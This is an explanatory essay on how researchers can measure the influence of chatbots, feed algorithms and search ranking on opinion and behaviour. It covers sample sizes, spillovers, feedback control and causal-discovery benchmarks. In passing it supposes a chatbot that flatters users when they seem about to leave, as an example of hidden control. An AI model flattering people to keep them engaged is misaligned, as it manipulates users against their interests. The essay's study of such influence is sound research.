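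Records on individuals can help far more, provided that exposure differs between people in the same state. If access varied at random from person to person, the study could compare millions of people instead of 50 states. When opinion is evenly divided, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 50 points. By the formula, detecting an average shift of 0.3 points would take about 436,000 people with access and as many without. That is a large survey but a small fraction of a popular chatbot's users.

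Most of those people would never use the chatbot, so they add noise without adding any effect. If records from before the release could identify who would use it, the analyst could compare only those people in the two groups. The expected shift would then be 1 point instead of 0.3, and about 39,000 people per group would be enough. This is about one-eleventh of the original sample, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect (1/0.3² ≈ 11). If people's earlier answers also predicted half of the variance in their later ones, about 20,000 per group would be enough.

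These calculations assume that access to the chatbot was assigned at random. If people chose for themselves whether to use it, a larger sample would not remove the resulting bias, and a bias of even 2 points would be twice as large as the effect.

### What a null result rules out

If the chatbot in the example had no effect, 95 percent of studies would find no significant effect. With the true effect of 0.3 points, about 92 percent still would. A null result is almost equally likely either way, so someone who already thought the chatbot probably influenced opinion would have practically no reason to reconsider.

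The confidence interval is more informative than the verdict on whether there was an effect. If the estimate were exactly zero, the interval would run from −1.1 to +1.1 points. That would rule out an average shift among users of more than about 3.7 points, so it would be evidence against strong persuasion of every user but not against a 1-point shift. Humlum and Vestergaard's null result for Danish workers is likewise useful because its margins of error excluded all but small average effects.

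Researchers can make null results easier to interpret by publishing the minimum detectable effect alongside them. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) does so for experiments with only 12 independent clusters of data. It calculates power by simulating its own analysis, because the usual formulas ignore the correlation within teams and would have overstated the experiments' sensitivity. For one group of outcomes, the simulations never reached 80 percent power, even with effects as large as ten standard errors, so a null result for those outcomes provides almost no evidence about whether an effect exists.

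## What if everyone is exposed, or the influence spreads and persists?

The example of the 50 states assumed that a chatbot available in half of them changes nobody's mind in the other half. Comparisons of users with non-users need a similar assumption, that a person's outcome does not depend on who else is exposed. Statisticians call this no interference, and it is hard to believe for anything that people talk about.

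### How spillovers hide an effect

Suppose that a chatbot shifts its users' support for a policy by 3 points. Non-users talk to users and read what they write, so their support shifts by 2 points. If half of the population uses the chatbot, the average shift is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 points

If an AI system shifts its users by 3 points and they pass on 2 points to non-users, comparing the two groups gives 3 − 2 = 1 point. Neither random assignment nor a larger sample would fix this. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025), on the economics blog Truth on the Market, explains that the effect on the treated group is the difference-in-differences estimate plus the treatment's effect on the comparison group. Here that is 1 + 2 = 3 points, but the comparison does not reveal the 2. If users passed on the whole shift, both groups would move by 3 points and the estimate would be zero.

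Spillovers can also make an effect look too large, as when a chatbot's users get job interviews that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) gives the example of a college subsidy. An experiment that offers it to a few students would show how many more of them enroll. If every student got the offer, the extra graduates would reduce the wage advantage of a degree, so enrollment would rise less than the experiment suggested. The paper cites a case in which ignoring this response would make the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

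Some effects appear only when enough people are exposed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical experiment that raises the demand for electricity at randomly chosen substations. If only a few are chosen, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, but if enough are chosen, the whole grid loses power, including the comparison substations. In both cases the chosen and comparison substations look the same, so a careless analyst would conclude that demand does not cause blackouts.

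### The missing intercept

Researchers often compare places with more and less use of a technology instead of individual users and non-users. This captures spillovers among neighbors, but not those that reach the whole country. Suppose that the 2-point spillover comes from national news and social media, so it reaches everyone equally. The shift in each region is then

shift = 2 + 1 × share of people who use the chatbot

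Support rises by 2.2 points where 20 percent of people use the chatbot and by 2.8 points where 80 percent do. Dividing the 0.6-point difference between these increases by the 0.6 difference in the share of users gives an estimated slope of 1. An analyst who multiplies this slope by the national share of users, 0.5, gets a total effect of 0.5 points, which is a fifth of the true effect of 2.5 points.

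The 2 in the equation is the intercept, the part of the shift that all regions share. A regression with a separate constant for each period includes this part in the constant, along with everything else that changed nationally. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Comparing regions cannot identify the shared effect, because the differences between regions would be the same whether it was 2, 0 or −2.

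Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) work through an economic version in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*. Suppose a rise in national military spending brings more money to Virginia than to Wisconsin. In their simplified model, each extra dollar spent in a state raises that state's output by a dollar. But the central bank responds to the national rise in spending by raising interest rates, which reduces output in every state, so each extra dollar raises national output by less than a dollar. Comparing Virginia with Wisconsin misses this reduction because both states face the same interest rate.

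This problem affects real estimates too. The economist Benjamin Moll's slides on *The Missing Intercept Problem* discuss a well-known 2013 study of American regions, which attributed a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment to import competition. That figure comes from multiplying a regional estimate by the total growth in Chinese imports, which requires strong assumptions.

In the extreme case, a chatbot update reaches the whole world on one day, and people's exposure differs only in how much they use the chatbot. Comparing heavy with light users misses any effect the two groups share, and heavy users probably differed from light users before the update. Comparing everyone before and after the update captures the shared effect but mixes it with the effects of whatever else happened at the time.

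### Google's AI summaries and Reddit

Sometimes a company's rules leave a comparison group even after a wide release. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above its search results and link to their sources. Google's ordinary results include Reddit communities for sexual and other adult material, but the Overviews do not cite them. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* therefore used 34,329 adult communities as the comparison group for 70,683 general ones, from January 2024 to July 2025.

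The summaries reached all American users on May 14, 2024, and six more countries on August 15. The study's main analysis starts the treatment in August, so its "before" period includes three months in which Americans already had the summaries. If the summaries increased activity on Reddit during those months, the baseline is too high and the estimate too low. Starting the treatment in May fixes the baseline but counts those three months as full exposure, although most countries did not yet have the feature.

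| Start of treatment | Daily comments | Daily commenters |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 (US release) | +10.1% | +10.5% |
| August 15 (international release) | +12.0% | +12.4% |

Leaving out the three months avoids both problems. The two published estimates imply that the estimated increase in comments would then be about 12.5 percent, so the choice of date matters little here. They also imply that general communities gained only about 1 percent during those three months, which is surprisingly little for a release in the country with the most Reddit users. Google may have shown few summaries at first, or part of the later growth may have had other causes.

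Politics is one possible explanation, because people are more likely to discuss elections in general communities than in adult ones. The "after" period includes the 2024 American presidential election, and the estimated effect peaked in February 2025, the month after the new president took office. Dropping that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2 percent, but the months around it were also full of political news. But it is hard for politics alone to explain why communities of all sizes gained, and why small and medium-sized ones gained most in percentage terms.

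Spillovers could also bias the estimate. General communities gained about 9.2 comments a day on average, and adult communities lost about 3.4, so more than a quarter of the estimated effect is a decline in the comparison group. If the summaries drew people away from adult communities, the estimate would count their departure as a gain for the general ones. The study cites evidence that about 98 percent of people who post in adult communities do not post in general ones, which makes this unlikely on a large scale, although some people may keep separate accounts. The missing intercept also remains a problem, because the comparison would not show an overall drop in Reddit visits caused by AI search if it affected both kinds of community equally.

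The gain was temporary. In August 2025, Google released AI Mode worldwide, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page. By November, the estimated effect on Reddit was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Turning X's feed algorithm on and off

Other effects may outlast the system that caused them. The social network X lets users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed that reorders those posts and adds others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The main sample was 4,965 people.

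Before the experiment, 24 percent of participants used the chronological feed. The researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for these participants and of turning it off for the other 76 percent. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (p = 0.02) | +0.9 (p = 0.40) |
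| Considers criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (p = 0.02) | −1.0 (p = 0.45) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 (p = 0.01) | −0.8 (p = 0.61) |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (p = 0.03) | +0.2 (p = 0.86) |

On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 percent range of 0.04 to 0.21. Turning it off moved them by 0.02, and the published p-value implies a range of about −0.03 to +0.06. That range rules out a reversal anywhere near 0.12. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

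Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17 percent of posts, compared with 15) and far fewer posts from news organizations (11 percent, compared with 27). Users who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched.

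This is good evidence that the algorithm's influence would partly survive its removal, but the experiment compared two groups who had originally chosen different feeds, rather than turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but they acknowledge that the groups may have differed in personality too. If people who chose the algorithmic feed were harder to influence, turning it off would have done nothing even if its effects normally faded.

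New follows are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The share of people following any conservative account rose by only half as much as the share without a positive view of Ukraine's president. Some people may have changed their minds because of posts they saw, then had no particular reason to change back.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiments only turned algorithms off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

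Users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced by about a third the content that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

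These results may show only that turning off a feed algorithm has little effect on the politics of people who have used it for years. The X experiment suggests this narrower reading because it also found no effect from turning the algorithm off. By 2020, Meta's algorithms could already have shaped users' opinions and the accounts they followed. Many people instead took the results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

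Interference adds to the problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that participants' friends kept their algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends saw and passed on. An algorithm that rewards angry posts may also lead people to write more of them, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes. Changing the feeds of a few thousand readers would not change what everyone else writes.

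The comparison group's algorithm also changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of election fraud. Around that time, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed partly with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

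Changing an existing feed can still affect attitudes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Their sample of 9,386 people included a comparison group with ordinary feeds. The new algorithms, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties, lowered an index of that hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone, partly because content creators would adapt to it, which the experiment could not measure.

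### What a ban or outage can measure

As the earlier example of a month-long block showed, a ban cannot reveal influence that outlasts access. If the influence partly fades during the interruption, then

change during the interruption = −(share of the effect that fades) × (effect built up so far)

Suppose an algorithm has shifted its users' opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, and a tenth of this shift fades during a month-long ban. The ban then moves opinion back by 0.012 standard deviations, which even the X experiment would have been unlikely to detect. An estimate of zero could therefore mean that the system had no influence or that its influence lasts. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how quickly the effect fades, and they can't learn that from a ban alone.

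Interruptions are more informative about effects that depend on continued access. Italy's ChatGPT ban could reveal something about how much code programmers wrote with ChatGPT's help, but it would have been a poor test of whether ChatGPT had changed their vocabulary or political views, since those changes could persist after access ended. If only some people lose access, those who still have it can also keep passing the system's influence on to them.

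The effect also depends on how much of a platform is removed. Gauthier and colleagues note that paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Unlike turning off a platform's algorithm, leaving the platform also stops people from seeing the accounts they follow.

### Comparing whole regions or networks

One remedy for spillovers is to compare whole groups. If half of the people in some regions use the chatbot and nobody in the others does, and the influence stays within each region, comparing the regions gives the correct average shift of 2.5 points. The estimate then includes spillovers between neighbors instead of being biased by them.

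The assumption is that influence does not spread between groups. If the regions without the chatbot shift by half a point because their residents read text from elsewhere, the estimate falls to 2 points. A national effect that reaches all regions equally does not show up in the estimate at all.

For social media, groups of friends may be better units than regions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that an experiment avoids interference only if a participant's friends and family on the platform all receive the same treatment, and they knew of no experiment that did this. Friendship networks overlap, so any division will leave some connections between groups. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) analyzes what an estimate measures when researchers are wrong about who influences whom.

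Using larger groups keeps more of the spillovers within each group but leaves fewer groups to compare. This lowers the risk of interference but raises the smallest effect the analysis can detect.

### Exposure mapping

Another approach is to estimate the spillovers directly. An exposure mapping is a rule that sorts people by their own treatment and that of the people around them. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes a simple one with four categories, which for a chatbot could be:

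- uses the chatbot and knows another user
- uses it and knows no other user
- does not use it but knows a user
- does not use it and knows no user

Grouping people by whether they use the AI system and whether they know a user reduces each person's potential outcomes from 2^N, in principle, to four. If non-users who know a user shift by 2 points and non-users who don't know one do not shift at all, comparing these two groups reveals the spillover that an ordinary comparison of users with non-users would hide.

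However, the mapping has to be right. If people in the last group hear the chatbot's arguments from friends of friends and shift by half a point, the estimated spillover falls from 2 points to 1.5. Researchers could add categories for friends of friends, but each category would then contain fewer people, which makes the estimates noisier. They also have to deal with confounding, because people who know many chatbot users probably resemble those users in other ways.

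*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) argues that researchers rarely know enough about how people affect each other to specify the mapping correctly. It shows that researchers can still estimate the average difference between two categories if the resulting errors are well behaved. That estimate is useful, but it is not the effect of the whole system on everyone. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) instead calculates a range of possible effects, assuming that the network is fully known. Researchers studying a chatbot seldom have such a network, because the chatbot's influence may travel through private conversations, or through a news article that millions read without knowing that a chatbot helped write it.

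### Dose-response across places

If nobody is completely unexposed, researchers can compare places with different levels of use, as in the example of the missing intercept. This dose-response approach assumes that the places would otherwise have followed parallel trends. To turn the slope into a total effect, the analyst must also assume that the effect grows in proportion to use and would be zero in a place with no users. In the example, the effect in a place with no users differs from zero by 2 points.

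Even the slope can be misleading if places affect each other. *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (2025) studies comparisons of regions that are more or less exposed to a change in a world price, such as the price of gold. When the change also alters prices in other industries, those industries' responses can bias the estimate. Studies that combine occupations' exposure scores with the date of ChatGPT's launch have a similar structure. If office workers who can't find jobs move into less exposed occupations, employment in the comparison group changes too.

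Economists have tried to recover the missing intercept, the effect common to all regions that regional comparisons leave out, by adding evidence from changes over time. In *The Missing Intercept in Cross-Regional Regressions*, Wolf (2019) estimates the national effects of a change in household spending using existing estimates for government spending. This works if the whole economy responds to both in the same way. There is no comparably well-studied substitute for a chatbot's effect on opinion.

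Matthes and colleagues combine regional and national data in a single model. They assume that a few common influences explain most of the movement that regions share, and that these influences are unrelated to each other. They then use known differences in regional exposure to work out when the influence they are studying rose or fell. They learned relatively little about the national effect of government spending from yearly data on American states, but using quarterly data on counties, they found large effects of stock market wealth on national employment.

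Stock prices and military spending have risen and fallen many times, so the model can draw on many observations of how the whole country responds. A chatbot is launched only once, and later updates could provide more observations only if researchers knew when each one happened and what it changed.

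## Can records reveal a system that reacts to what it influences?

The methods described so far work best when an AI system stays the same after it is introduced. Many deployed systems instead respond to the people they affect. A recommendation algorithm changes what it shows when people's viewing changes, and a chatbot may soften its tone when a user gets annoyed. This feedback can hide even a large effect from anyone who has only observational records.

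A thermostat is the simplest example. Let y be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, d the difference that the weather alone would produce, and u the amount of heating. If each unit of heating adds b degrees, then

y = d + bu

Suppose the thermostat always sets u = −d/b, so that y = d − d = 0. If the weather alone would leave the room 10 degrees too cold and each unit of heating adds 2 degrees, the furnace runs at 5 units. On a milder day, when the room would be 4 degrees too cold, it runs at 2 units. The records show the heating varying while the temperature stays constant. An analyst would find no correlation between them and might conclude that the furnace does not warm the room.

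Recording the weather does not solve the problem. Any two days with the same weather also have the same heating, so comparing them cannot reveal the heating's effect.

Imperfect control can be even more misleading. If the thermostat offsets only 80 percent of the weather's effect, the room is 2 degrees too cold on the first day and 0.8 degrees too cold on the second. The room is coldest when the furnace runs hardest, so the heating seems to cool it. Similarly, if a chatbot flattered users whenever they seemed about to leave, and this kept most but not all of them, the records could suggest that flattery drives users away.

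### The faithfulness assumption

Many methods for inferring causes from records assume that such cancellations do not happen. Under this assumption, which statisticians call faithfulness, two variables are independent, with or without adjustment for other variables, only when the causal structure requires it. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums it up as "no causation without correlation".

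The usual defense is that an exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) gives an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can directly raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were exactly the same size, women who took the pill would get thrombosis as often as women who did not. An analyst who concluded that the pill had no effect on thrombosis could not discover the mistake from the records, because they would look the same if the pill and thrombosis had no effect on each other and both influenced the chance of pregnancy.

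*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) describes cancellations like this as a long-standing obstacle for the field. They otherwise arise only by coincidence, but a controller produces them by working as intended. Kennaway simulated a controller acting on a variable that is also subject to a random disturbance. The controller raises its output while the variable is below target and lowers it while the variable is above.

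| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

In these simulations, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero, so the variables with a direct link look unrelated. The two variables that have no direct link look almost perfectly related. Neither a longer record nor a small change in the controller's settings alters this pattern.

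Faithfulness matters most for causal discovery methods, which are used to infer from records of many variables which ones affect which. Many of these methods delete the link between two variables as soon as the two appear independent. Kennaway examined several, including some that allow for feedback, and found that their assumptions rule out control systems. When applied to control systems anyway, these methods fail to find the true causal structure.

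Natural experiments don't require faithfulness, but something must interrupt the feedback. If the furnace breaks down on the coldest day, the temperature falls by 10 degrees and the furnace's effect becomes obvious. An outage or ban can reveal an AI system's influence in the same way, unless that influence continues after people lose access to the system.

Kennaway also describes a test for hidden controllers. The researcher disturbs something that should affect the outcome. If the outcome barely moves, the researcher looks for whatever changed to oppose the disturbance. Suppose a price increase should have made many people cancel a chatbot subscription, but few did, and the chatbot became noticeably more flattering that week. That would be a reason to suspect control, though the researcher would need good evidence of how many cancellations to expect.

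### Performative power

Feedback can also make a system's predictions come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a platform that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. They distinguish learning (discovering what people already prefer) from steering (changing what people do). Both can make predictions more accurate, so a platform's accuracy does not show how much it has influenced its users.

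Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a platform could steer people. Let z(u) be person u's behavior under the current system, and z_f(u) the same person's behavior if the platform took some other action f, such as changing its ranking algorithm. With N people, the platform's performative power is

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

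Here E is the expected value, which averages over chance, and the sum runs over all N people. Because the formula uses distances, changes in opposite directions do not cancel. An action that lengthened half of all job searches by two months and shortened the other half by two months would imply a performative power of at least two months, even though its average effect would be zero.

Performative power describes what a platform could do rather than what it has done. It depends on which people, behaviors and actions the researcher includes. Researchers usually can't try every action, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on performative power, because the largest effect must be at least as big.

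Hardt and colleagues apply this to the order of items on a page. Suppose the platform swapped the top two items for everyone, and the share of people choosing the item that had been first fell by β. Then P is at least β, for three reasons. The swap is one of the actions available to the platform. Each person's overall choices change at least as much as their choice of that one item. The average size of these changes is also at least as large as the net change in the share, because increases and decreases can partly cancel in the net change.

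The proof assumes no interference between users. Without this assumption, researchers could not add up the effects of separate swaps to get the effect of swapping the items for everyone. The assumption is more plausible for shoe searches than for political news that people pass on to friends.

### How much does a search engine's ranking matter?

Comparing clicks on first-ranked and second-ranked ads would exaggerate the effect of position, because search engines tend to rank ads higher when people are likely to click them. A 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam instead used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. The search engine ranked ads by score, so when two ads had nearly equal scores, a tiny difference decided which came first. A jump in clicks where the order switches is therefore probably due to position.

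Hardt and colleagues report that the study found the first slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second. For every 10,000 displays, the second slot drew about 233 clicks and the first drew 48 more, an increase of 21 percent. If people's searches do not affect one another, the search engine's performative power over ad clicks is therefore at least 0.0048.

This approach needs the ranking scores, which outsiders rarely have. It also measures the effect only for ads that nearly tied, and it would be biased if advertisers could adjust their bids to land just above the threshold.

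Researchers can also change the ranking without the platform's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for 85 volunteers over five months. Swapping Google's top two ordinary results cut the share of clicks on the original first result from 43 to 24 percent. Moving it to third place cut its clicks by more than half.

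By these figures, an ordinary result that drops from first to second place loses about 44 percent of its clicks, and an ad loses about 17 percent. The two studies cover different kinds of links, so the gap does not mean the regression discontinuity was wrong. But a regulator who used the ad estimate as a lower bound on the search engine's power over all its results could greatly understate that power.

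Both studies measure immediate clicks. A change in ranking could redirect many clicks without changing what anyone believes, or gradually change beliefs in a way neither study would detect.

### A platform as a controller

In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked when ordinary records are enough to measure a platform's influence, even if the platform chooses every action in response to its users. They call this influence the steerability of consumption, the difference between what people would consume, on average, after one action and after another.

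In the simplest version of the model, x(t) is the number of hours someone spends watching cryptocurrency videos in week t, and u(t) is the number of such videos the platform recommends afterwards.

x(t) = A × x(t − 1) + B × u(t − 1) + noise

A measures how far the viewer's habit carries over from week to week, and B is the effect of each recommendation. If the platform sets its recommendations entirely by the latest viewing, u(t) = C × x(t), then substituting this into the first equation gives

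x(t) = (A + BC) × x(t − 1) + noise

The records reveal C and the sum A + BC, but never B. Suppose the platform recommends one video for every two hours watched, so C = 0.5, and the records show that A + BC = 0.7. The following explanations fit equally well:

| Carry-over of habit (A) | Effect of each recommendation, in hours (B) | A + BC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

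Recommendations might increase viewing, reduce it or have no effect. The effect is not identifiable, so even unlimited records from every viewer could not settle the question.

### How two shocks can identify the effect

The situation improves if the platform's actions also depend on its own past actions. Many platforms avoid overreacting to a single week, for example by keeping some of the previous week's recommendations. In the model, this adds a term:

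u(t) = C × x(t) + D × u(t − 1)

Suppose C and D are both 0.5. Two viewers start with no interest in cryptocurrency. In week 1, something makes the first viewer watch four hours. In week 2, other events bring both viewers to four hours.

| | First viewer | Second viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in week 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Recommendations after week 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hours in week 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Recommendations after week 2 | 3 | 2 |
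| Expected hours in week 3 if A = 0.5 and B = 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Expected hours in week 3 if A = 0.7 and B = 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The viewers watch the same amount in week 2 but get different recommendations, because the platform still takes week 1 into account. One extra recommendation leads to 0.4 extra hours of viewing in week 3 if recommendations work, and to none if they don't. The average difference across many such pairs reveals B.

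This works only if outside influences, which Cheng and colleagues call consumption shocks, affect viewing in both weeks. If viewers differed only because of a shock in week 1, everyone's recommendations after week 2 would be the same multiple of their week 2 viewing hours. Two viewers with equal hours that week would then have no difference in recommendations to compare.

Cheng and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the effects need not be linear. An auditor who sees only one step (viewing, the recommendations that followed, and the next week's viewing) can identify the effect if there were shocks in the two weeks before the outcome. With fewer shocks, different effects can produce identical records, depending on how the viewers started.

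In the linear model, one shock can be enough if the auditor sees a longer sequence. Suppose the first viewer's four hours in week 1 are the only shock, and viewing then falls to 2.8 hours in week 2 and 2.36 in week 3. The platform makes 2 recommendations after week 1 and 2.4 after week 2, so

4A + 2B = 2.8

2.8A + 2.4B = 2.36

The only solution is A = 0.5 and B = 0.4. If D were zero, the platform would make only 1.4 recommendations after week 2, and the second equation would repeat the first on a smaller scale.

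### Does the model fit a chatbot with a long memory?

The results of Cheng and colleagues depend on strong assumptions:

- Next week's behavior depends only on this week's behavior and the platform's latest action, apart from new shocks. This is the Markov assumption.
- The effects of habit and of the platform's action add together, and neither changes over time.
- Shocks in different weeks are independent of each other and of how viewers started.
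- The shocks are varied enough, and the platform responsive enough, to produce every combination of behavior and action.
- The auditor has records of the platform's actions and of everything else that affects both those actions and later behavior.

Cheng and colleagues defend the Markov assumption for recommendation systems because platforms often retrain their models daily or hourly, so recent data matter most. Analysts can also include a summary of long-term habits in each week's record.

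The Markov assumption is much less plausible for a chatbot that remembers past conversations. The chatbot might bring up something a user mentioned six months ago, and the user might still be thinking about an argument from last spring. Analysts could restore the assumption by including everything the chatbot and the user remember, but then hardly any two users would be similar enough to compare.

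Cheng and colleagues showed this problem with records of avocado prices and sales in two American regions. They classed each period's price and sales as high or low and grouped periods by their recent sales history. When the history covered one past period, both high and low prices followed every history. When it covered nine, there were 145 histories, far fewer than a chatbot's memory can distinguish. High prices never followed 73 of them, so the records contained no information about what a high price would have done after those histories.

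Independent shocks are also hard to find. A jump in the price of Bitcoin might keep someone interested for weeks, and the auditor could mistake this lasting interest for the effect of recommendations. If the same news affects every user equally, it creates no differences between them. The auditor would also need to measure users' opinions repeatedly, and a chatbot's replies are much harder to summarize than recommendations.

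Random variation in a chatbot's replies could identify the effect without the two shocks needed for the platform in the model, but only for someone with detailed logs. An outsider with monthly survey data has little chance of estimating B for a chatbot with a long memory.

### Searching for causes in time series

Scientists who study climate, ecosystems or the brain often can't experiment on the whole system either. They have developed methods to look for causal links in how several records change over time. These methods seem well suited to studying AI's influence because they don't require a release date or comparison group.

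**Granger causality**, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969, tests whether one series helps predict another. To ask whether chatbot use affects anxiety, the analyst predicts this week's anxiety from its own past, then adds past chatbot use:

anxiety(t) = a × anxiety(t − 1) + b × use(t − 1) + error

If b clearly differs from zero, chatbot use "Granger-causes" anxiety. Analysts usually include several past weeks and other variables. The basic version requires linear relationships that stay the same over time and records of every important common cause.

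**Transfer entropy** measures the same kind of improvement without assuming a straight line:

transfer entropy = uncertainty about y given its own past − uncertainty about y given the past of both y and x

Transfer entropy is usually measured in bits. Suppose a yes-or-no outcome is as hard to predict from its own past as a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the past of x raises the chance of a correct prediction from 50 to 75 percent, the uncertainty falls to 0.81 bits, and the transfer entropy is 0.19 bits. The method needs a lot of data because it must estimate the probability of every combination of values. If each variable has ten levels, the current outcome and the two previous values of both the outcome and x have 100,000 possible combinations.

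**Convergent cross mapping**, which the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, tests whether x affects y by estimating x from the history of y. If x affects y, that history should contain traces of x. To estimate x today, the analyst finds earlier times when y had followed a similar path and averages the values x had then. If the estimates become more accurate, or converge, as the analyst uses more of the record, that is evidence that x affects y. The method suits systems that follow fairly regular rules and return to similar states, such as interacting animal populations. It is less suited to public opinion, which is much noisier, or to one-time events such as the first release of a chatbot.

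**PCMCI**, by Jakob Runge and colleagues, handles many time series at once. For each variable, it first drops past values that add no information once it takes others into account, which leaves a short list of possible causes. It then tests each possible link again while adjusting for the likely causes of both variables. This reduces false positives from series that change slowly. But PCMCI relies on faithfulness, records of all common causes, and a suitable test of independence.

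### How these methods go wrong

Hidden common causes can cause errors in all four methods. Suppose students use chatbots more in the week before an essay is due and feel most anxious in the week of the deadline. Past chatbot use will then predict anxiety even if it has no effect on it. PCMCI could remove the false link only if the deadlines were on record. Convergent cross mapping can produce a similar error when a strong shared cycle, such as the school year, drives both series.

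Feedback causes the opposite error. When a platform bases its recommendations entirely on the latest viewing (u = Cx), past recommendations add no information to past viewing, so Granger causality and transfer entropy would show no influence, however large B was. With a perfect thermostat, PCMCI would delete the link between heating and temperature, and convergent cross mapping could recover nothing about the heating from a temperature that never changes.

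Coarse sampling can hide a causal link completely. Kennaway's example is a capacitor, an electrical component in which the rate of change of the voltage exactly determines the current. When Kennaway simulated a randomly varying voltage and sampled both quantities at intervals longer than the time over which the voltage stayed correlated with its past values, all the statistical information connecting them disappeared. Similarly, if a chatbot reacts to a user's mood within seconds and its effect on that mood fades within days, monthly surveys may contain no trace of either. Coarse sampling can also make a one-way effect with a short delay look like two variables influencing each other at the same time.

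### A benchmark with 33 kinds of trouble

In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested how much violated assumptions matter in practice. They simulated time series with known causal links, broke one assumption at a time in 33 ways, and ran ten methods about 30 million times in total. The violations included hidden common causes, cancellations, measurement errors and relationships that changed over time.

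Each score below is the number of wrong or missing links divided by the number of true links, averaged over all the violations. Lower is better, and a method that reported no links would score 1. The maximum lag is the longest delay between cause and effect that the method considers.

| Method | Correct maximum lag | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granger-style regression | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
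| Simple correlation at each delay | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| PCMCI | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

PCMCI did slightly worse on average than simple correlation, although it can recover the true links when its assumptions hold. Part of the difficulty was identifying the correct delays. When the methods only had to identify which variable affected which, at any delay, Granger-style regression scored 0.33 and the other two scored about 0.45. The averages also depend on how severe the violations were, and Stein and colleagues made most violations more severe until simple correlation did no better than chance.

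The test favored the methods in other ways. The researchers used the true answers to choose the best cutoff for reporting a link, and they picked each method's best-performing settings. The series had 250 or 1,000 time steps, while a monthly record that began with ChatGPT's launch would have about 48. The 33 violations did not include feedback loops, because the researchers saw no meaningful way to increase them step by step. Convergent cross mapping was not one of the ten methods tested.

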